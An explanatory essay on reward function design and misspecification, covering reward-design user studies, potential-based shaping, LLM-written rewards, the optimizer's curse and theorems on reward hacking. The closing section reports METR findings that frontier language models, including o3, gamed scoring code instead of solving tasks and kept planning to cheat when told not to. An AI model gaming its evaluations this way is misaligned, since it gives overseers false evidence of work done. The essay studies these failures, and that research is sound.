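A correlation of 0.07 is almost useless for prediction. If one function beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it also does so at 0.8 only about 53 or 54 times in 100, ignoring ties.

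Some functions performed very differently when the discount factor or learning algorithm changed. One gave −1 in every state except the best, where it gave 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger out of 400,000, but with 0.99 they averaged only about 13,000. Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 agents in each setting to confirm this. With another function, agents averaged 232,055 steps out of a million using DDQN and 107 using A2C. When the test was run 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap remained, but the first result had exaggerated it, as extreme results picked from a large set usually do.

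The correlations need more caution. Changing the discount factor changes the objective as well as the learning, because it determines how much delayed rewards count. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the objective, but its correlation was still only 0.11. Random variation between runs also changes the ranking of functions that perform about equally well. And 107 functions are too few to distinguish most of the figures in the lower half of the table from a weak correlation.

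Even so, a function that one team has tuned until it works may fail for a team with a different algorithm. Booth and colleagues call such a function overfit, meaning that it does better than some alternative in the settings where the designer tested it but worse on average across the wider range of settings where people might use it. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because it favours the algorithm that the designer used while tuning. Two algorithms shared a best function in only one comparison, where PPO and A2C both did best with the true measure.

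### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The participants were 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and a postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and could earn a bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. The food and water moved whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward function had to work wherever the food and water were.

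Every available algorithm could learn from the true measure, which gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Participants didn't need to add anything to it, but 97 per cent of them added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. Almost all participants tried at least two functions, and the average was 4.1.

To keep learning errors from affecting the results, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, a planning method that uses the full rules of the world, to calculate a near-optimal policy for each submitted function. A function passed if this policy avoided hunger as well as the policy for the true measure did. In a world of at most 36 cells, 25 of the 30 functions passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 per cent, failed to encode the task.

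The loop itself may explain some of these failures. The food and water are in opposite corners about a third of the time, so a participant who trained only the required three agents had roughly a 30 per cent chance of never seeing that layout.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final choice passed in the easiest layout. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents with standard settings on every function these people had tried. For 15 of the 22, a function they had abandoned clearly beat the one they submitted with at least one algorithm. For example, one participant abandoned a function that gave DDQN agents 138,092 steps without hunger and submitted one that gave them 1,031.

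The 68 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 steps out of a million, and the more functions a participant had abandoned, the more likely it was that one would lead by that much by chance. The test also didn't account for the algorithm the participant had chosen, so a submission could count as overfit even if it was the best choice for that algorithm. The 53 per cent figure is stronger evidence because it comes from near-optimal policies and doesn't depend on how well any algorithm learned.

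Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single task with a known measure of success. Their method wouldn't work for the many real tasks where the designer has no such measure. They also say that their definition of overfitting ignores the order in which people try things, even though a designer is more likely to adjust an algorithm's settings next than to switch algorithms. The participants were mostly students who had an hour, so professionals with more time might do better, although their tasks are usually much harder.

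### Why one expert's agent would never stop drinking

Participant 25 reasoned that it's best for the agent to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and worst for it to be both. In between, they ranked being hungry but not thirsty above being thirsty but not hungry. Their submitted scores follow that order.

| State of the agent | True measure | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
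| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

This makes some sense as a judgement about which situations are promising, because an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and it earns 0.3 on every step if it stays at the water.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. The agent can walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, which takes about ten steps on average, and walk back. The table compares that trip with 28 steps of continuous drinking, assuming that drinking keeps thirst away.

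| What the agent does | Reward from participant 25's function | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food (9 steps) | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 0 |
| Eats (10 steps) | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| Walks back thirsty (9 steps) | 9 × (−1) = −9 | 0 |
| Whole trip (28 steps) | 3.7 | 10 |
| Stays and drinks (28 steps) | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |

The agent earns more than twice as much by never eating. Even this comparison overstates the return from the trip, since the agent has only a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without getting thirsty. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy for this function is to drink indefinitely.

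Participant 23 remarked that the agent would rather collect positive rewards at the water than look for food, but still submitted −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the four states. The function works when the food is three steps away, because a trip earns about 11.4 points, compared with 8 for drinking over the same 16 steps. With the food nine steps away, the totals are almost level at about 14 each, and the risk of getting thirsty on the way makes drinking better, so the function fails.

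Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants scored states by how good they seemed, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent visits each state. They consider this the main cause of the invalid functions. Knox and Stone had earlier seen the same short-sighted approach in non-experts who trained agents through feedback. A lack of training therefore doesn't fully explain the mistake. People find it much more natural to judge a situation than to work out how much reward an agent could collect by staying in it.

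### Guiding an agent without paying it to go in circles

A reward for quenching thirst is an example of reward shaping, because it guides the agent towards the goal but isn't part of the goal. In the best-known failure of shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In an early version, they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

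Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it rides towards a goal 1,000 metres away and loses none for riding away from it. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 40 metres across takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal on one half of the lap and 40 metres farther away on the other, so each lap earns 40 points. After 25 laps, the agent has earned as much as it would by reaching the goal, and it can go on earning.

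Knox and colleagues suggest a way to confirm a loophole like this. The designer takes the run with the undesirable behaviour, removes that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the two returns. An agent that rides 30 laps and then goes straight to the goal earns 2,200 points, compared with 1,000 without the laps, so the reward function rewards circling.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. They showed that potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′, avoids them. Φ(s) is the potential of state s, which the designer can set according to how promising the state seems. The agent then gains reward for moving to a more promising state and loses it if it moves back.

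For a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. The designer can set the potential at the end of a run to zero. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Either way, every run that starts in s₀ receives the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the addition can't change which policy is best.

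For the bicycle, the designer can use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Without discounting, the agent gains one point for each metre towards the goal and loses one point for each metre away from it, so a lap earns 40 − 40 = 0. With discounting, a lap can earn a small amount, but the agent gets correspondingly less later.

Participant 25's scores would also have been harmless as potentials, where the designer keeps the true measure as the reward and adds only the changes in the score. A hungry and thirsty agent would get an extra 0.3 − (−1) = 1.3 for its first drink, nothing extra for further drinks, and a penalty of 1.3 for getting thirsty again, so it would have a reason to visit the water but not to stay there.

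*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result and identifies every change to a reward function that leaves the best policies the same.

The guarantee covers the best policy, but a poor potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains that, in algorithms such as Q-learning, an agent makes the same updates throughout learning whether it gets the extra rewards or instead starts with the potentials as its estimates. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to a first guess about which states are promising, which the agent corrects with experience. It also preserves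 any mistake in the original reward function, so if that function ignores the ambulance bay, no potential will stop the taxi from parking there.

### Correcting the function or helping the learner

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes. Designers may tune shaping rewards if they keep them separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of how the agent solves the problem. They may also change the true reward if they learn more about what the task requires by watching the agent, but only to reflect what they learned.

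The ambulance bay is an example of the second purpose. When the operator sees the taxi parked there and objects, the designer learns of a preference that was missing from the function. The new penalty would be right for any learning algorithm, even one that found the perfect policy. Lowering the crash penalty so that a half-trained taxi will leave the garage helps only the learner, because the operator's view of crashes hasn't changed.

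A faulty utility function and poor training can produce the same behaviour. A taxi that stays in the garage may have too high a crash penalty, or it may not have learned to drive. The designer can find out which with the indifference check, since it doesn't need a trained agent. The check compares the utility of staying parked with the utility of driving at the highest crash risk the operator would accept. If driving has the higher utility, the penalty isn't too high and the designer should change the training.

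Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the problem and one that can be tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. Other researchers can then replace the second without changing what counts as success. This would make revisions easier to judge, but the designer must know the true measure of success, or at least commit to one. Many designers start watching the optimiser and revising the function because they don't have such a measure yet. Booth and colleagues therefore also see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants instead of a complete statement of it.

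Overfitting can also come from the length of training, whichever algorithm the designer chooses. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they watched while tuning the function. The extra training can lead to behaviour that the designer never saw.

### Letting a language model run the loop

Language models can now write and revise the function. The best-known early system is Eureka, from 2023. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and keeps the function whose policy scores best on the task. It then gives the model a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which the model wrote eight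 functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

With Eureka, the designer doesn't have to write the reward, but someone still has to write the score used to choose the best candidate. Later systems replace that score with other kinds of judgement.

| System | What judges the policies during the search |
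|---|---|
| Eureka | A score from the benchmark, such as the success rate |
| Text2Reward, interactive version | A person who watches videos and writes comments |
| REvolve | People who choose between pairs of videos |
| RDA | A vision-language model that rates frames from a video |
| ROOT | A video-language model that describes what went wrong |

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published systems on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the reward functions. The researchers gave almost every system the same budget of 40 trained policies per search. REvolve did best overall, although the benchmark's own measures replaced REvolve's usual human judges. No other system consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 features that such systems use, and only four clearly helped. Most of the four were simple, such as giving the model a summary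 of the results instead of all the details.

Extra rounds brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because the models usually write weighted sums, as people do, and then mostly adjust the weights. They also measured how far each round's best function was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance shrank significantly in one and grew in ten, so the search improved the robots' scores without generally bringing the functions closer to the benchmark's. This doesn't prove overfitting, since quite different functions can lead to the same behaviour. But the researchers trained policies with only one learning algorithm per benchmark, so it's unclear whether the functions would work with another.

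Finally, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips and rated whether the robot had completed its task and, for most of the clips, whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their ratings of completion agreed well with the benchmark score on robot-arm tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Nine humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reward that counted as success for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. In another simulation, a robot with a good score for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

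Two raters who know the tasks well are a very small sample, but it doesn't take a large survey to establish that hopping backwards isn't walking. In these cases the language model produced a reward function that led to a high score, as it was meant to, but the people who wrote the score had made a mistake in it.

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) try to deal with this by having a model watch the robot. Their example is a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. A reward for moving forward doesn't distinguish this from trotting, but anyone watching the video can see the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of each trained policy and describes what doesn't match the instruction. The system stores these descriptions with the reward functions and measurements in a tree of past experiments. One language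 model proposes the next change, another criticises it, and a third decides which earlier function to revise and how.

Sadikoglu and colleagues checked the final policies in three ways. A panel of three other models gave ROOT's policies an average score of 4.14 out of 5 on seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the strongest rival system. ROOT ranked first or second on every task when measured in the simulator. For three of the tasks, people compared videos of ROOT's policies with videos of its rivals' and, excluding ties, preferred ROOT's 51 to 63 per cent of the time.

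The memory of past experiments seems to matter a lot. Without it, average accuracy on three tasks fell from 51 to 11 per cent, and without either the memory or the video feedback it fell to 2 per cent. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test the system with memory but without video, so the value of watching the robot is less clear. Their margins of error come from repeated runs of one chosen policy, so a new search might turn out differently.

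Models that judge videos also make mistakes. The panel in the ROOT study gave one rival system 3.94 for trotting, although the simulator measured an accuracy of zero. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a model scored clips that didn't show whether the robot had succeeded, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves. For low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. For the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. So as the policies improve, a system that relies on such a model gets worse guidance about which function to keep.

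## Why the best plan under a slightly wrong function can be very bad

An optimiser chooses the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the function overrates it. A function that is nearly right for most plans can therefore be badly wrong for the one the optimiser chooses.

The machine optimises the written objective, while the intended objective is the one that would match the client's preferences. The written objective is misspecified if it ranks any options differently from the intended one. Regret is the intended utility the client loses because the machine follows its chosen policy instead of the best one under the intended objective.

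A small misspecification can cause large regret in at least three ways. A wide search can pick out plans that the function overrates. The function can leave out something that competes for resources with the things it includes. Or the function can be badly wrong about a case that rarely came up in the designer's checks.

### Searching through many plans

Suppose a taxi has three routes that are equally good for the operator, and the function's score for each route is off by a random amount that averages zero. The taxi takes the route with the highest score, and that score is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen route's score is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. This overestimate grows with the number of routes.

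| Equally good options | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The first three figures come from Smith and Winkler. The others follow from the formula for the largest of n random numbers, which Ben-Haim (2019) gives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution, as a short proof in the notes shows. Let s be a plan's score and v its true value, let c be the plan with the highest score, and let b be the plan that is truly best. Then

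s(c) − v(c) ≥ s(c) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the second because no plan has a higher score than c. The last quantity is the error for one fixed plan, which averages zero, so the error for the chosen plan averages at least zero. The same inequalities also imply that the average regret can't exceed the average amount by which the chosen plan is overrated.

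When the routes are equally good, the operator expects too much of the winner but loses nothing by taking it. The operator does lose when the function is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose the taxi has one familiar route, which the function scores correctly, and n unfamiliar routes, each worse by 1 unit. The scores for the unfamiliar routes have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar route outscores the familiar one with probability 0.16, and at least one of them does so with probability 1 − 0.841ⁿ.

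| Unfamiliar routes in the search | Chance that the taxi takes one | Operator's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.82 |
| 100 | more than 99.99% | 1.00 |

A more thorough search makes this operator worse off, even though the function is right on average about every route.

The loss shrinks when the best option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with equally spaced true values, but an error made the overrating look too small, and they later published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With gaps of one standard deviation, the average overrating is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the overrating falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 per cent of the time.

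Assuming independent errors is also pessimistic for a written utility function, because one wrong weight shifts the scores of many plans together. Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the chosen option is overrated on average by half the size of one error. If the errors always match, the average overrating is zero. A million routes through the same streets therefore have fewer than a million independent errors, and the table's last row is an upper extreme. Unfamiliar kinds of plan are more worrying, because their errors may differ from those of the plans the designer has checked.

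### Leaving something out

Random errors at least average out over the full list of plans. An omitted attribute pushes the optimiser in the same direction every time.

Suppose the taxi operator has a budget of 100 units to spend on punctuality (x) and maintenance (y). The intended utility is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either helps less than the one before. The designer forgets maintenance and writes √x. At first the operator spends 25 on each and leaves 50 unspent. The optimiser spends the unused money on punctuality, then starts taking money from maintenance.

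| Stage | x | y | Written utility | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Unspent money gone | 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| Maintenance cut to 10 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| Maintenance cut to 1 | 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Written utility at its maximum | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The written utility rises at every stage. The intended utility rises to 13.7, close to its maximum of 14.1 (50 on each), and then falls back to where it started, so the operator would have been better off if the optimiser had stopped halfway. The last unit taken from maintenance adds 0.05 to the written utility and removes 0.95 from the intended one.

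In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out in general when this happens. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the client's utility rises continuously with each of them. A constraint, such as a budget, limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what it allows. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The machine receives a function that covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. It keeps changing the world until that function is as high as possible.

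Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any maintenance money were left, the machine could still raise its score by spending it on punctuality, so the process wouldn't have settled.

The harm depends on how low the attribute can go. In the table, maintenance spending cannot fall below zero, and the operator ends up no worse off than at the start. Suppose the operator can also let the taxis deteriorate. Each unit of neglect frees another unit for punctuality and subtracts 1 from the intended utility. With 44 units of neglect, the written utility rises to √144 = 12, while the intended utility falls to 12 − 44 = −32. With 300 units, the written utility is 20 and the intended utility is −280.

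The second theorem gives conditions under which this loss has no limit. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of possible states of the world in which the client has at least u is compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the client. Then for any incomplete function and any level u, however low, full optimisation brings the client down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If some of these sets aren't compact, there is an incomplete function and a way of optimising it that keeps returning the client to some acceptable level.

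Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and eventually shrinks to zero as the attribute grows, if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if an extra unit of any attribute always uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint.

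When the utility function is a straight line, with no diminishing returns, leaving out half of what the operator values can be harmless. Suppose the intended utility is x + y, where x stands for punctuality and y for maintenance, but the written utility is only x. Moving money from maintenance to punctuality lowers y by exactly as much as it raises x. The taxi company ends up with no maintenance budget, but its intended utility is still 100, the highest it could have been.

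In the paper's example, a content platform's utility is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Maximizing the true utility sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a function that includes only two of them raises those two to about 7.1 and reduces the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. The platform starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, and it eventually ends up with less utility than it started with, whichever two attributes the designer includes.

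These theorems describe a model in which nobody stops the machine or revises its function. Real attributes also have limits, so real losses aren't unbounded. But the first theorem holds even when losses are limited, so a designer can usefully ask how bad the lowest possible value would be for anything the function leaves out. A taxi ride with the lowest possible smoothness may just be unpleasant, but the lowest possible safety for pedestrians would be much worse.

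### Rare cases with large errors

A function can include every attribute and still be dangerous if its errors are concentrated in a few places. Suppose the taxi earns 10 points for an ordinary completed trip. In one trip out of 10,000, the taxi ends up in an odd situation that the function overrates by 1,000 points. For example, the designer's program might count the same arrival over and over while the taxi rolls back and forth across the edge of the drop-off zone. The function is exactly right about every other trip. Its average error is then

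1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 points,

which is 1 per cent of the value of a completed trip. The designer could reasonably call that accurate. There is even a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 randomly chosen test trips would include no such case at all.

But the optimiser's policy can change which trips occur, so they may no longer resemble the ones the designer sampled. If the taxi can cause the odd situation, the best policy under the written function does so on every trip. The average error then rises from 0.1 to 1,000, even though the function hasn't changed.

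*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar case, where the error also looks modest in the state where it occurs. An agent gets M points for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way to the goal, it can pass through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. The written function gives M/20 points in that intermediate state, where the intended function gives none, and the two functions match everywhere else.

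Suppose M is 100 and each attempt at the goal takes about 1,000 steps. An agent that keeps trying earns about 0.1 points per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 points per step and never reaches the goal. If the designer checks the function on agents that pass through the intermediate state once per attempt, the average error is only 5/1,000 = 0.005 points per step. But the best policy under that function is to stay in the intermediate state, where the error is 5 points on every step. Participant 25's agent in Hungry Thirsty stayed at the water for the same reason.

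The problem remains when we measure agreement by correlation instead of average error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, who compare the written and intended rewards along the path of a reference policy, such as a human driver or an earlier version of the taxi. If the reference policy never takes some action in some state, the correlation doesn't limit the error there, just as a list of comparisons doesn't limit the error on trips that aren't on the list.

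### When a small error stays small

A designer can rule out large regret by limiting the largest error instead of the average one. Let G be a policy's expected intended return and H its expected written return. Suppose they differ by at most ε for every policy. If the optimiser picks c and the best policy is b, then

G(b) − G(c) ≤ [H(b) + ε] − [H(c) − ε] = H(b) − H(c) + 2ε ≤ 2ε,

because c has the highest written return. So if the taxi's function is never wrong by more than half a point, the operator loses at most one point. If the best policy is also more than one point better than every other, the optimiser finds it. This is also why close estimates of the five airport outcomes were good enough.

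The average error on the test trips can also give a guarantee if the optimised policy produces a similar mix of trips. If the policy makes no kind of trip more than K times as common as it was among the test trips, its average error is at most K times the test average. With a test average of 0.1 points and K = 2, the policy's average error is at most 0.2 points. In the drop-off example, K is 10,000, so the limit is 1,000 points, and the taxi's average error reaches it.

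Liu and colleagues prove a more refined version. They measure the rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between written and intended reward, g the new policy's average written reward, and d a measure of how differently it behaves from the reference policy. The gain in intended reward is then at least

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(d − g²).

The difference d is the chi-squared divergence between what the two policies do. It is 0 if they do the same things equally often, and 99 if the new policy always does something the reference policy does one time in a hundred. Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy raises the written reward by one standard deviation. If d is 2, the intended reward rises by at least 0.46. If d is 99, the formula guarantees only that it falls by no more than 3.4. An operator who sees this score can therefore be confident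 that the intended reward rose if the taxi drives much like the human driver, but can conclude very little if it drives in a completely different way.

The guarantee needs two assumptions that are hard to check. First, the designer must know the correlation, even though they can't observe the intended reward directly. Second, the new policy must do only things the reference policy sometimes does, which excludes the inventive solutions that people often use an optimiser to find.

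Short searches are safer too. In the maintenance example, the first 50 units of spending helped the operator. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough increase in the written function's value always helps the client if two conditions hold. The function must include the attributes the client currently values most relative to the resources they require, and the machine must take resources from omitted attributes only when it needs them. The theorem doesn't establish how far the machine can go before its progress starts to hurt the client.

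### How rarely a simplified objective is safe

Designers usually simplify on purpose, hoping that the parts they leave out won't matter. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when that hope is justified. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the functions are unhackable, and raising the return under the written function can't lower the return under the intended one. The definition allows ties, so the written function can score two policies equally even if the intended function ranks one higher.

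One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Both the written function and the intended one give points for each clean room.

| Intended points (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written points | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the written function ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In the last row, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the client values the kitchen at 3 points and the other two at 2.5 combined. Ignoring the kitchen was harmless in the first row, as was rounding the values in the third, but small changes in the numbers made both hackable. A designer who doesn't know the intended values can't tell the harmless cases from the hackable ones.

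The two safe rows also depend on the robot never acting at random. In the first row, suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. The first has the higher written return (1 compared with 0.9), but the second has the higher intended return (1.9 compared with 1). So the pair becomes hackable once the robot can act at random.

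Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that, in the environments their theorem covers, if the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

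The argument uses a standard gamble. Suppose the written and intended functions agree on the best and worst policies, and scale both so that the worst has return 0 and the best has return 1. If the functions aren't equivalent, they must give some third policy different returns, say 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start and follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Both functions give this a return of 0.5, so one ranks the coin toss above the third policy and the other ranks it below, which makes the pair hackable. Agents often can't remember a coin toss, and for those that can't, the paper uses a different proof based on how often each policy visits each state.

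The result still holds if the agent considers only policies whose return is close to the best, or only policies with almost no randomness. It fails if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable function that isn't equivalent to the intended one, though it may not be much simpler. In an environment with two states, two actions and four non-random policies, a simplified function could make two policies tie in return, but any attempt to make three tie made all four tie.

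According to the theorem, a function written for a narrow task, such as driving to the airport, that leaves out everything else the operator cares about will always rank some pair of policies differently from the operator's full preferences. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers may need to encode broad human values or stop relying on reward optimisation.

The definition is very strict, though, as the paper acknowledges when it calls hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. Its written function would rank that below washing the dishes, so the pair of functions is hackable, but no dishwashing robot is likely to face the choice. The definition also ignores how much the client loses. In the first row of the table, a robot that maximises the written function cleans at least the attic and the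 bedroom, and the client loses at most one point out of three.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, also from Laidlaw and colleagues. It counts a function as hackable only if its best policy gives the client less than a reference policy does. This is closer to the operator's question of whether the optimised taxi is worse than the old one.

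Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect reward functions for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some of these cases, and in earlier work on Atari games, the returns under the imperfect and intended reward functions rose together for a while before the intended return suddenly collapsed. A designer who stopped checking during the first phase would have missed the collapse. Because the researchers built the imperfect functions themselves, five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary practice.

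### What happened in recorded cases

Many real agents have scored highly in ways nobody wanted. As with the taxi that stays in the garage, the written objective may have rewarded the behaviour, or the fault may be in the learning, the data or the simulator.

The best-known case is an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016). Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

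The written objective rewarded this, since circling earned more than completing the course normally. The score had probably seemed adequate because people who play the game usually try to finish, so a high score and a good race tended to go together. This is the same gap between the checks and the optimised policy as in the drop-off example, and the same kind of loophole as in the bicycle case. The agent knew nothing about racing and couldn't tell what the researchers intended.

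In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases of such behaviour and attributed it to misspecification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. They point out that a weaker algorithm may miss the intricate solution that a stronger one finds, and so come closer to what the designer wanted.

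Their collection also includes cases where the function may not be the problem. A bug in one simulator let a robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. A function that rewards forward movement might work well for a real robot, which couldn't slide that way. Krakovna and colleagues still call this misspecification, since they count the training environment as part of the specification. The distinction matters to a designer, though, because the remedy is to fix the simulator's physics and leave the reward alone.

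Language models are harder to diagnose. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that recent models sometimes got high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring or the task's set-up instead of solving the problem. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where it eventually appeared in every run of one task. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

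METR then added different instructions to one task and ran o3 twenty times with each. The figures below come from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that reproduces METR's results. They show how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
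| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With twenty runs each, the difference between 70 and 80 per cent is only two runs, so the table gives no good evidence that any instruction helped. Ignorance of the designer's wishes does not explain the behaviour either. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and the model answered no each time, but on some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

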